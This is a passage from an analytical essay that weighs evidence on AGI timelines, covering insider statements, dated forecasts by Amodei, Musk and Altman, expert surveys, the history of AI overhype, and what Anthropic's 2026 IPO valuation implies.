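Some insiders have taken a financial risk to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions as well, but Coxon still had some equity in November, when he pledged to donate it, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. The pledge is arguably better evidence of his sincerity than the resignation, because someone who describes Anthropic's technology as terrifyingly powerful while holding Anthropic shares might profit from the description, and donating the shares removes that motive. Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google in the weeks after Coxon left Anthropic, worked on a team designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, not on safety research. He thought AI was already moving too fast.

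Employees who resign over AI risk give something up, which is good evidence that they are sincere, but it doesn't show that they think AGI is likely soon. Someone who sees only a 10% chance that their work will help kill everyone has an excellent reason to leave. A list of resignations also leaves out employees who looked at the same models and were not alarmed, since they had no reason to resign in protest.

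By contrast, people who stay at AI companies can issue warnings without giving anything up. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and urged the industry to leave its default path. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should require it to.

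Sincere people can also share a mistaken belief. Prospect argues that technology companies have promoted a myth of their own genius so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". Leaders who believe it would do very well on Alexander's tests and could still be wrong about when AGI will arrive.

### Predictions with dates

A better check on accuracy is to compare dated predictions with what happened. The most closely examined one is about programming. In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

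The later of the first two deadlines fell in September 2025. About a month after that, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AIs were writing nearer 50% of Anthropic's merged code, meaning code that engineers have accepted into the company's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Amodei had meanwhile told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly.

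If the forecast was about Anthropic, it came true between nine months and a year after its last deadline. Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The 90% in that headline also counts scripts and experimental code. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase, according to the company's share-offering documents, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

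Amodei hadn't limited his claim to Anthropic, and it was less accurate as a claim about all code. In *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, Thubron collected figures that other companies gave in 2026, including 75% at Google, 60% at Airbnb, about 50% at Robinhood and 35% at Fubo, though they didn't all count in the same way.

Redwood took Amodei's forecast to mean roughly a 65% chance of coming true within six months, which left a 35% chance of the miss that occurred. It judged that a more doubtful forecaster would have given a miss a little over twice that probability, so the result counts against Amodei, but only slightly. Redwood was more troubled by his reluctance to admit the miss. Its own revised guess, that the forecast would take nine to fifteen months to come true, also seems to have been slightly early.

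Daring Fireball had saved Amodei's forecast for its first anniversary, expecting it to look ridiculous. But *Claim Chowder* (2026) says that AI probably was generating 90% of new lines of code by then, and that Amodei's mistake was to oversimplify.

Here is how that forecast compares with other well-known ones by Amodei, Musk and Altman:

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
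|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | In an hour's conversation, AI could seem like "a generally well educated human" in two or three years | 2025–26 | Broadly right |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed; true at Anthropic up to a year later |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | Not reached, but hedged |
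| Amodei, March 2025 | Models match Nobel laureates in many fields in two to four years, with 70 or 80% confidence | 2027–29 | Open |
| Musk, April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" the next year | 2020 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human "within two years" | April 2026 | Missed |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | About 2030 or later | Open |
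| Altman, August 2026 | A system he would count as AGI by the end of the year | 31 December 2026 | Open |

Musk has the worst record. In almost every year from 2015 to 2025, he said that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. His car company, Tesla, began a small robotaxi service only in June 2025, with employees riding in the cars. Because he repeated the same forecast for ten years, his next one deserves almost no weight. Altman's forecasts are hard to score because "a few thousand days" could mean anything from five and a half years to nearly twenty-five, and because he decides what he would count as AGI.

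Amodei's record is better than Musk's. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he recalled predicting in 2019 that within five years AI models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. They did, although he was describing the prediction after it had come true. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said progress had gone about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", but that he might not have predicted the specific direction coding took.

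How one corrects for his optimism matters a great deal. His code forecast allowed at most six months, and it took fifteen to eighteen months to come true. It was up to a year late, or took up to three times as long as he said. The latest date he gave for models that match Nobel laureates is March 2029, four years after he made the forecast. Adding a year moves it to 2030, but tripling the four years moves it to 2037. We can't tell from a single miss which correction is right, and the table holds only forecasts famous enough for people to remember.

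A forecast can come true and still mean less than it seemed to. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. When Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, the median estimate was that AI had quadrupled their output, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. That is a large effect, but many people would imagine a much larger one on hearing that AI writes nearly all the code.

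### What insiders can see

People inside AI companies sometimes know things that outsiders don't. They use models before release and see measurements that the company may publish months later or never. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was leading 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of the year (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). More than 30,000 AI agents were working there at any one time. Staff had watched this happen for months while outsiders could only guess. An employee who said during those months that AI research was speeding up had evidence that went beyond published test results.

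This advantage fades as forecasts reach further ahead. An employee may know what the next model can do, but to predict the models of 2030, an insider has to extend the same trends as everyone else. Amodei's code forecast was about as favourable a case as an insider could get, because it concerned the near future and a product his own company made and used, but the date he gave was still too early. He was also imprecise about the present. In September 2025 he said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range that starts well above Redwood's estimate.

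Insiders also disagree with one another. According to Zvi, an independent blogger, 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2027. Zvi thought it crazy that the share wasn't above 95%. More than 40% of the staff are therefore less optimistic about Claude than he is, which suggests that not everyone with a stake simply talks up the product.

Former insiders have less reason to please investors, but their inside knowledge goes out of date. According to Zvi's *AI #194*, in November 2026 Kokotajlo's main scenario had AI rapidly improving itself in 2027, and Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021 and Kokotajlo in 2024. Their forecasts came when many people were revising their own, after the outside evaluator METR published findings based on Anthropic's internal data. They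 may be unusually good judges of such evidence, but by then they were relying mostly on public information.

Zvi warned readers not to treat these forecasts as assurances, and compared them to the statistician Nate Silver's forecast for the 2016 US election. Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance when others were 99% sure that Hillary Clinton would win. If she had won, Silver should have lost only a little credibility. Likewise, an uneventful 2027 should count somewhat against Kokotajlo and much less against Christiano, who described a risk without saying it was likely.

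When Wang announced that superintelligence is arriving, he drew on both public and private evidence. He was apparently reacting to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, while working with Claude. Anyone who had already taken that news into account learned little from Wang's reaction. Wang also said that forthcoming models could automate AI research, and he may well have known more about that than his readers did.

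How far to trust a statement depends partly on its form. Redwood puts little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, but believes specific and precise claims in Anthropic's *system cards*, the technical reports that accompany new models, because more people check them. Similar reasoning applies to Anthropic's figure of more than 90% for September 2026, which it gave in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where a false statement can lead to lawsuits and penalties. Wang's three words contained no number or date to check.

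## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

One obvious way to avoid the incentives of company leaders is to survey people who mostly work elsewhere. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest such survey, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. The newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month, along with *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's spring 2026 forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

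Two other surveys often come up in the debate, although neither asked when AGI will arrive. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, polled 475 people for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). About 67% of them were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The other survey, which the economist Basil Halperin helped to run, asked about AI and the American economy (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*).

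| Survey | When | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | AI researchers | When could machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AAAI | 2024–25 | Mostly academics | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Karger and colleagues | Published March 2026 | Economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters, the public | How fast will the US economy grow? | 2.5% a year |
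| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists? If so, when? | 80% chance; 2050 |

### What the answers mean

The LEAP panel's 2050 date for AGI is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100. The panel defines AGI as a system on sale to the public that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, or about 20% overall. These overall figures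 are rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

A 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implies a much longer timeline than most company leaders give. It is also far higher than the something like 1-in-1,000 chance that someone might give if they thought there was little or no evidence for AGI.

The 10% chance by 2027 in the AI Impacts survey is an average over all the researchers' answers. The average would be the same if every researcher gave 10% or if one in ten was certain and the rest gave it no chance. The actual answers varied widely, so the figure shows that some researchers outside the companies had short timelines in 2023, but not that the typical researcher did.

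Journalists have used the AAAI result as a verdict on the pursuit of AGI. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who contributed to the report, as saying that the "vast investments in scaling" always seemed misplaced to him. The 76% figure, which The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also reports, counts against treating the spending as proof that AGI is near. If most researchers thought that scaling would not produce AGI, investors who paid for scaling either disagreed with them or wanted something else. But a researcher can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI soon, because companies also look for new methods. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), the panel behind the report worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025,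 so "current approaches" meant the approaches of that time.

Forecasts of economic growth are a poor guide to when people expect AGI. Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can handle almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days, and in the "rapid" scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists saw a 61% chance that one of these two would happen. Yet their median growth forecast was 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run. Even if the rapid scenario came true, the economists expected growth of 3.5%.

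These economists therefore expect something near AGI to have much smaller effects than the term *transformative AI* implies. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to it, rather than of how soon such AI would arrive. The 2.5% is not evidence that economists think AGI is far off.

### How much the wording matters

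AI Impacts tested the effect of wording by giving different versions of its questions to randomly chosen groups. It asked some researchers how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that machines could do every task, and others how likely this was within 10, 20 or 50 years. The change in wording doubled the estimated wait, from a midpoint of 17 years among researchers who gave years to 34 among those who gave probabilities.

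The gap was even larger when the survey asked about jobs. Researchers expected machines to be able to do every *task* by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. A machine that can do all the tasks in a job can presumably do the job, so the dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are almost 70 years apart. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons and other particular workers, which may have made the difficulties more vivid. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without serious disruption. The gap isn't an accident of one sample, since it has exceeded 60 years in all three surveys that AI Impacts has run.

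LEAP had a different problem. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each description. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) rightly objected to this. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would still be 23%, though none of them would think a majority could choose it. The institute changed its report, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

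The same critic cited an earlier survey by the institute in which wording changed the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 by a factor of 750,000. The median was 5% among people who answered in percentages, so it must have been about 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of other unlikely events. People seem to be especially unreliable with very small probabilities, so surveys are a poor way to settle whether the chance of AGI soon is 1% or 0.1%.

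Some public forecasts don't define what they are forecasting. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without elaborating. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will judge this right or wrong in a year's time. Benaich does grade his own predictions, and by his count two of the previous year's ten came true, five partly did and three failed.

Wording matters less when researchers repeat the same question and compare the answers. Between 2022 and 2023, the AI Impacts midpoint for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the one for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. In the six years before that, the midpoint for tasks had moved by only one year. LEAP asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the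 superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are better evidence than the dates themselves, though we can't tell how much came from AI itself and how much from talk about it. ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI's dangers all came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

AI researchers know about AI, but Grace and colleagues point out that they may lack general skill at forecasting. In all three surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. Both groups work in the same field and can read the same papers, so something other than technical evidence is probably affecting their answers.

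Superforecasters have forecasting skill. Most earned the title in tournaments on world politics, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on how the panel works. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one study found they could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days away. But the AGI dates being forecast are decades away, and nobody has a comparable record over that span.

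All of these surveys are also getting old. The latest LEAP answers predate the autumn's mathematical results, and most of the AI Impacts answers that people still quote are more than three years old. Surveys can be much older than their publication dates suggest. AI Impacts asked its questions in 2023, but the journal article is dated October 2025. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) is a new posting of a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013.

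### Has AI always been overhyped?

Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, read histories of AI and tracked down the original predictions. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), he found one main period of excessive hopes for human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973. He was checking a claim that leads many doubters to see no need for expert surveys, which is that AI experts have been saying human-level AI is near ever since the 1950s. If the claim were true, another round of confident forecasts would be about as likely whether or not AGI was near.

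Those hopes were excessive. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put it between 1972 and 1989. He later named 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Some of the founders also thought, wrongly, that whatever made people good at chess would explain intelligence in general.

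Other famous examples are weaker. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, but Minsky denied saying it. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as almost ready to explore the moon when it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

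Muehlhauser also defends Simon's 1960 remark that machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. This does little to support the forecast, because comparative advantage determines who does a job, and people could keep some jobs even if machines were better at all of them. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do was still badly wrong.

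A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a less selective picture. Only 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years and 42% expected it to take longer. Most were therefore more cautious than Good or Simon. But about three in five chose a period that had ended by 2022, so the profession as a whole was too optimistic, not just its most quoted members.

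Funding fell as the difficulties became clear. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for the British government, which then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. American military funding fell around the same time. Muehlhauser found few experts after that who discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within a couple of decades.

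Funding returned in the early 1980s with *expert systems*, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job. By 1986, one that configured orders for the computer maker DEC was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thinks this excitement was mostly about useful products, though he calls the evidence mixed. Japan did launch a ten-year plan to build "intelligent computers". Researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn one another about what would follow if they promised too much.

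The expert-systems boom of the 1980s is relevant to estimating how often investors pour money into AI when AGI is not near, since AGI was then at least forty years away. But hardly anyone at the time said the money was a sign of AGI, so the boom can't be counted as a second false alarm.

Statistical studies of old predictions don't settle much either. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found in 2012 that more than a third of the dated predictions they examined put AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which fits the complaint that AI is always about twenty years off. They also found that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Their data came from a collection that contractors made for a research institute, which belonged to the same small community as many of the forecasters. Muehlhauser looked at 65 forecasts in a version of this collection. Five came from the earliest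 AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists and 23 from interviews by a single person. Most early papers gave no date, and scientists who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

### What Karnofsky took from the history

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, used the review in 2021 to answer people who said that AI had been overhyped many times before. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he accepts that expectations were probably too high between 1956 and 1973, but he sees little reason in this to hold careful estimates today to a much higher standard. He put the chance of AI that can automate scientific progress at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

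He is right that the history doesn't contain repeated waves of failed AGI forecasts. But a single wave is enough to worry about when it included the founders of the field, who knew as much about AI as anyone alive and still gave dates that were wrong by decades. That wave may also be the only full test that confident AGI forecasts have had. The review should stop doubters from saying that such forecasts have always failed, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to trust the current ones.

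The review also ends in 2016. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about the industry, recalls loud debates in 2023 and 2024 about dangers that didn't arrive when people said they would. He thinks the competitive culture around San Francisco amplifies every worry about AI (Lambert 2026, *Where I stand on RSI*). Muehlhauser's material may also have been one-sided. According to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, an essay on the history of American AI, insiders and developers wrote most of the accounts we have. The essay also treats the 1980s as a second period of promise. Karnofsky acknowledges that the review came from his own foundation.

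Some people think Karnofsky's side was too cautious. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argues that Open Philanthropy had bad timelines and promoted them at the expense of saner ones. We can't yet score a forecast of a 10% chance by 2036, but given this complaint, it would be odd to treat the foundation as a source of hype.

Of the early critics of AI, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus looks best in hindsight. Muehlhauser expected little from Dreyfus's 1965 report, but after reading it he concluded that its criticisms of the methods of the day were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded to the report, and often misrepresented it when they did. Anyone who deferred to them would have missed the best argument available. Muehlhauser admits that he might have deferred too, assuming that Dreyfus must be wrong somewhere because the experts were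 unimpressed. This is a good case for fergusq's advice to weigh arguments instead of people, provided that one can tell which critics have good arguments. Muehlhauser found another early sceptic, the librarian Mortimer Taube, so unconvincing that he stopped reading after four chapters.

### Forecasts that were too slow

More recently, forecasters have underestimated AI progress, especially in mathematics. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated the probability that an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025. Both groups had thought it unlikely, but the experts' estimate was nearly four times as high, so on this question their knowledge of AI was more useful than general forecasting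 skill.

LEAP's experts also underestimated how soon AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems with a $1 million prize for each. Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that in 2025 they gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2030, and 60% by 2040. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* dates OpenAI's announcement of its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, to 8 September 2026. If the experts' 20% were spread evenly over the years to 2030, the chance of a solution by that date would be only 4% or 5%. In November Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, according to Zvi's *AI #196*.

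AI nearly reached the level that one LEAP forecast predicted for the end of 2026 before the survey had even closed. The evaluator METR tracks the longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take human experts. The record was 1.5 hours when the spring 2026 survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

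Such cases are memorable because they were surprising, so they don't show that experts always underestimate AI. Less famous forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked predictions on five tests related to AI research and found that the median was mostly about right. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Their median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. People with short timelines can evidently make sensible predictions a year ahead, though this only mildly supports their predictions about 2030.

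Some milestones also came late. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares predictions from AI Impacts surveys with what happened. AI could write simple programs in 2021, five years earlier than predicted. But the researchers surveyed had also expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and that hadn't happened when the table was published. Researchers in the later surveys predicted later dates for 15 of the 18 milestones that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016.

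No single correction would fix experts' forecasts, because their dates have been too late for mathematics and some programming, and too early for robots and certain games. AGI means being good at *nearly all* cognitive tasks, so its date depends on the abilities that take longest. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold would simply be AGI. Sanderson said it would be another benchmark like the others. In June 2026 Patel called this answer "very wise and correct" in *Grant Sanderson*.

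Some sceptics have nonetheless admitted a larger mistake. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls thinking that acquaintances who staked their careers on AI were making a bad bet, but the bet succeeded more than he could have imagined. They had bet that AI would matter enormously, which can be true even if AGI does not arrive soon.

AI's skill at forecasting has also been a surprise. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in September 2026. A year earlier, the forecaster who wrote Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) had said that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. The same forecaster now thinks they are close.

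### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

The mathematical results led Patel to shorten his AI forecasts. He had once suggested a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

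Patel starts from AI's existing strength at well-defined problems with answers that a computer can check. Much of mathematics isn't like this, and the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions or opening new fields. Patel thinks AI research needs less of that, because its goal is a method that works, and researchers can check whether a new model predicts unseen text better than the last one. Many advances came from combining known ideas, and a friend of his at an AI company thinks someone could have invented the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. If AI takes over this work, Patel expects several years' progress in one year, and he expects the resulting systems to be better at everything else.

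Critics attack the step from checkable research to general ability. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing a good measure of progress is most of the work, because a system can score well on a bad measure without getting any smarter. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests measures that would be hard to fake, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He also says that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve Millennium Prize problems still can't edit his videos. His forecast therefore depends on faster AI research also improving the abilities that have lagged so far.

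Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees around a 20% chance that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, on the same programme, put the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep making large gains from a fixed supply of computer chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that it could. His median date for full automation is 2040.

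Going from Erdil's 20% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. That is a real disagreement, but much smaller than the one between either man and someone who gives AGI this decade a 1 in 1,000 chance. Erdil is the more cautious of the two, but his date for full automation is ten years earlier than the midpoint LEAP's experts gave in the spring for a somewhat easier standard.

Many people shortened their timelines after METR's November report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and Patel cites that report too, so these recent changes of mind should not all be counted separately. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of these people were reacting late to evidence they should have absorbed months earlier, and he worries that some are now overreacting. Someone who has read the METR report and followed the mathematics already has most of the evidence that moved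 Patel, so his change of mind should shift their own estimate only a little.

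## What the prices of AI companies imply

Investors in AI companies have more reason to think carefully about AGI than survey respondents do, because they lose money if they pay too much for shares. But it is hard to infer what investors expect from share prices, because buyers with very different expectations can arrive at the same price.

### An average over outcomes

A buyer who doesn't know how a company will turn out can multiply its value in each possible outcome by the chance of that outcome, and add up the results. Suppose investors value an AI company at $1.5 trillion. They might think it has a 5% chance of building AGI and being worth $30 trillion, and will otherwise be worth nothing (0.05 × 30 = 1.5). Or they might give AGI no chance at all, but expect the company to earn $75 billion a year and be willing to pay 20 times that profit (20 × 75 = 1,500). We can't tell from the price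 which of these they believe, and plenty of other beliefs fit it too:

| Chance of AGI | Company's value with AGI | Company's value without AGI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 5% | $30 trillion | nothing | $1.5 trillion |
| 10% | $6 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 50% | $1 trillion | $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

The investors in the bottom row think AGI is as likely as not, but expect it to *halve* their company's value. They might expect this because AGI could hurt shareholders in several ways.

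These sums ignore discounting, which means counting future money as worth less than money today. Discounting matters a lot for a pure bet on AGI. If the $30 trillion would arrive in ten years and buyers want to earn 10% a year, it is worth about $11.6 trillion to them now, so they need a 13% chance of success to pay $1.5 trillion. If it would arrive in twenty years, they need a 34% chance. The same price could therefore reflect a small chance of AGI soon or a much larger chance of AGI later, which makes it hard to infer a timeline from the price.

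The $30 trillion payoff is invented. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives the same figure for the size of its market, but that is an estimate of what customers might spend on everything a company like Anthropic could sell. It isn't an estimate of what Anthropic's shares could be worth, because competitors would take some of the spending and costs would absorb more.

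### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had originally proposed, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At that price the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar claims that may become shares.

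The offering covered only about one in eighteen of the shares in the larger count, so the $1.5 trillion figure is based on what the buyers of those shares paid.

Anthropic's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave outsiders their first detailed look at its finances. Kiplinger (2026) reports that revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, and that the operating loss was $1.3 billion. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, but an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The company has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

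The filing also shows a net loss of about $104 billion for the nine months, which is mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that investors can convert into shares. As investors became more optimistic, the company's value rose and the notes became worth more, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company. Zvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held about $131 billion of it.

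To earn $75 billion a year, Anthropic would need a profit nearly as large as its present revenue, which was running at an annual rate of $81 billion at the end of October. If it kept 27.5 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it would need about $273 billion in revenue, more than three times the October rate. The offering valuation rested on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue in 2028, according to Euronext's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*. The price was nearly eight times the sales the company hoped to make two years later. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's IPO valuation to rest on $190-200 bn revenue bet for 2028* notes that investors commonly value fast-growing software companies at a multiple of revenue, but don't usually look so far ahead.

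The 27.5% margin comes from Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who specialises in valuing companies. His *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (2026) values Anthropic at $1.475 trillion, very close to the offering valuation, based on its prospectus rather than on what investors seemed willing to pay. He assumed that revenue would approach $1 trillion by 2036 and that investors would want a return of 9.74% a year, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Anthropic Really Worth?* (2026).

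Damodaran's method doesn't require an estimate of the chance of AGI, but its result depends heavily on how well the business does. In his best case, with revenue of $1.5 trillion in 2036, Anthropic is worth $4.04 trillion today. In his worst case, with revenue of $200 billion, it is worth less than nothing because it has committed to pay for so much computing.

Others find even the ordinary story hard to believe. In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, the newsletter econjared (2026) started from $2 trillion, the top of the range of valuations expected before Anthropic's offering. It assumed that investors want a return of 10% a year, which would bring the valuation to $3.2 trillion by 2031, and that they will then pay the usual multiple of profit for a technology company. On those assumptions, Anthropic needs $519 billion in annual revenue by 2031, more than 14 times Google's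 inflation-adjusted revenue five years after it went public. The required revenue scales with the starting valuation, so $1.5 trillion would require about $390 billion.

Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, objects to valuing AI companies by forecasting their cash flows. He has written a book on valuing private companies, and he argues that the inputs to such models matter far more than the mathematics. Forecasting the cash flows of an electricity utility may be reasonable, but he doubts that anyone knows what the AI industry will look like in five years. If he is right, Damodaran's agreement with the market is weak evidence that the price is correct. It is still good evidence that a professional can justify the price without mentioning AGI, so we cannot infer a belief in AGI from a $1.5 trillion valuation alone.

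### What the data centres have to earn

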